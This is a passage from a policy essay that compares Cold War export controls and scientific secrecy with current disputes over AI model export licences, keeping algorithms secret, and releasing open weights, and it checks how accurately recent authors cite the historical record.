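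The same problem arose with finished models in June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to Fable on 1 July. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* put it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Other tests show larger gaps, especially in hacking, so GLM-5.2 was probably not a full substitute for the models Washington was worried about.

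An unpublished method at a leading company might meet all four conditions, but only until someone else found it. The weights of the strongest closed models are a clearer case, because the models' hacking capabilities are useful immediately and rivals may not have an equally strong model for months. The panel wrote its conditions for government-funded universities and never suggested that companies should give away their secrets.

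A short publication delay also matters more in AI than it did for Soviet technology in 1982. The 60 days that the panel would have allowed for reviewing a borderline paper would have made little difference to Soviet designers who took five to ten years to use a new technology. But 60 days is more than a quarter of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, and Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay for some papers is almost as long as that gap. Even a short delay might protect most of a paper's competitive value, if nobody else published the same idea first.

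### The case for keeping algorithms secret

Aschenbrenner's case is mainly about what leading companies have not published. He argued that methods become about three times as efficient every year, and that American labs might build up secrets worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power if they could keep them. He estimated that export controls had raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs by perhaps three times, so careless security could undo the controls. He thought the secrets could be protected, because only a few dozen people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works, and trading firms already protect ideas that an employee could explain in an hour.

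Secrets would have to last for years to give a large advantage. At his rate of progress, a seven-month lead is equivalent to only about twice the computing power. A tenfold advantage requires keeping secrets for two years, and a hundredfold advantage requires four. He expected further gains from better ways of using models, which would shorten those times. But a rival with good researchers will find some of the same methods in two years, and Chinese labs have published important ones of their own.

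He also answered the objection that security slows research. He wrote that a country is better off keeping 90 percent of its speed and all of its secrets than losing its whole lead. But few real choices are that stark. If security slows the leader by 10 percent, its lead grows only if the rival slows by more than about 10 percent. The rival is likely to slow that much if it depends on leaks, but unlikely to if it relies mostly on its own ideas.

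Aschenbrenner's example is a good argument that basic science is not always safe to publish. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could work in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner wrote that this mistake ultimately doomed the German bomb. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also uses the episode as a precedent.

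The effect of the secrecy is uncertain. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, and the army seems to have preferred heavy water partly because pure graphite would have cost too much. The German project also had only a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's resources. Still, a single published number could have helped a capable rival, and the Soviet figures on journals and exchanges might lead people to overlook that risk.

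Secrecy has also tended not to last. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the leak of key information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union as a reason to doubt that an American lead in AI would hold. The Corson panel argued that the use of the bomb would have revealed its basic character even without spies, and that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. A company reveals that a new kind of model exists as soon as it sells access to it.

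*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes beyond company security, proposing that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of especially dangerous algorithmic insights. It also calls for research on historical precedents. The Soviet record offers little support for broad restrictions on publication, but it doesn't rule out narrow ones.

### The case for openness

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others, defends open weights. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. It also argues that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since someone can break into them or they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter acknowledges that nobody can recall weights after release. Nvidia sells the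 chips that people need to run open models.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts more emphasis on the fact that released models can't be recalled. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported his argument that a developer who releases weights can no longer cut off a user or update the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that rules based on such concerns could entrench the largest companies. Both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't show that either is wrong.

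The Soviet record can't settle this dispute, because it covers only one rival state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing model weights that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists would get them too, a risk that publishing a journal article on radar never created.

Researchers make a different case for openness. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues for releasing training data and code as well as weights, so that outsiders can study how a model came to behave as it does. Releasing all three would help science more than releasing weights alone, but rivals would also learn much more about how to build the next model.

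The Corson panel called its version of the case for openness "security by accomplishment". It cited the transistor, which American industry came to dominate after researchers shared information about it freely in the early 1950s. But the panel was willing to let rivals read American papers because it believed American industry could put new ideas to use faster. Against an equally fast rival, openness still speeds up American research, but it no longer guarantees a growing lead.

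An AI company can also publish selectively, keeping a training method secret while still reporting what its model can do. Toner told the senators that the information the public most needs about AI, such as the results of safety tests and companies' reasons for thinking their precautions sufficient, overlaps very little with the trade secrets that help a competitor.

### How accurately do recent writers use the Cold War record?

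Lind and Mastanduno cite the record fairly, but they simplify the Toshiba case. They write that American analysts discovered the advanced propellers in 1987 and that an investigation then uncovered the sales. A former employee of the trading company had already reported the sales to CoCom in a letter of December 1985, and the Japanese ministry first investigated in 1986. Their use of Philip Hanson's view that the CoCom embargo "probably" held back Soviet military development is better supported.

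Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked, but they judge it mostly by whether the West kept its lead, not by whether the Soviets got hold of banned goods. Their conclusion therefore conflicts less with Lind and Mastanduno's view than it seems to. They overstate one case, writing that the 1983 diversion of VAX computers directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. Authorities seized much of the shipment, and the Pentagon thought the Soviets wanted the machines for designing chips.

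Woodward and Rogoyski contrast CoCom, which restricted "machines and blueprints", with the June 2026 order, which restricted access to a running service. They are right that the order was new, but they make the older controls sound narrower than they were. By 1982, explaining a controlled process to a foreign visitor in the United States could already count as an export, and the Bucy report had advised officials to worry most about training and long-term contact.

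*Cold War Computer Arms Race*, an article from Marine Corps University, departs furthest from the evidence. It blames America's wish for "academic and economic cooperation" for giving the Soviets access to dual-use technology, and compares this with Chinese espionage today. The claim is sound for economic cooperation, since the Soviet Union openly bought truck-making machinery and bearing grinders, but much weaker for academic cooperation. Although a few exchange visitors, such as S. A. Gubin, worked on subjects with obvious military uses, the Corson panel found no Soviet weapon that had benefited from their visits.
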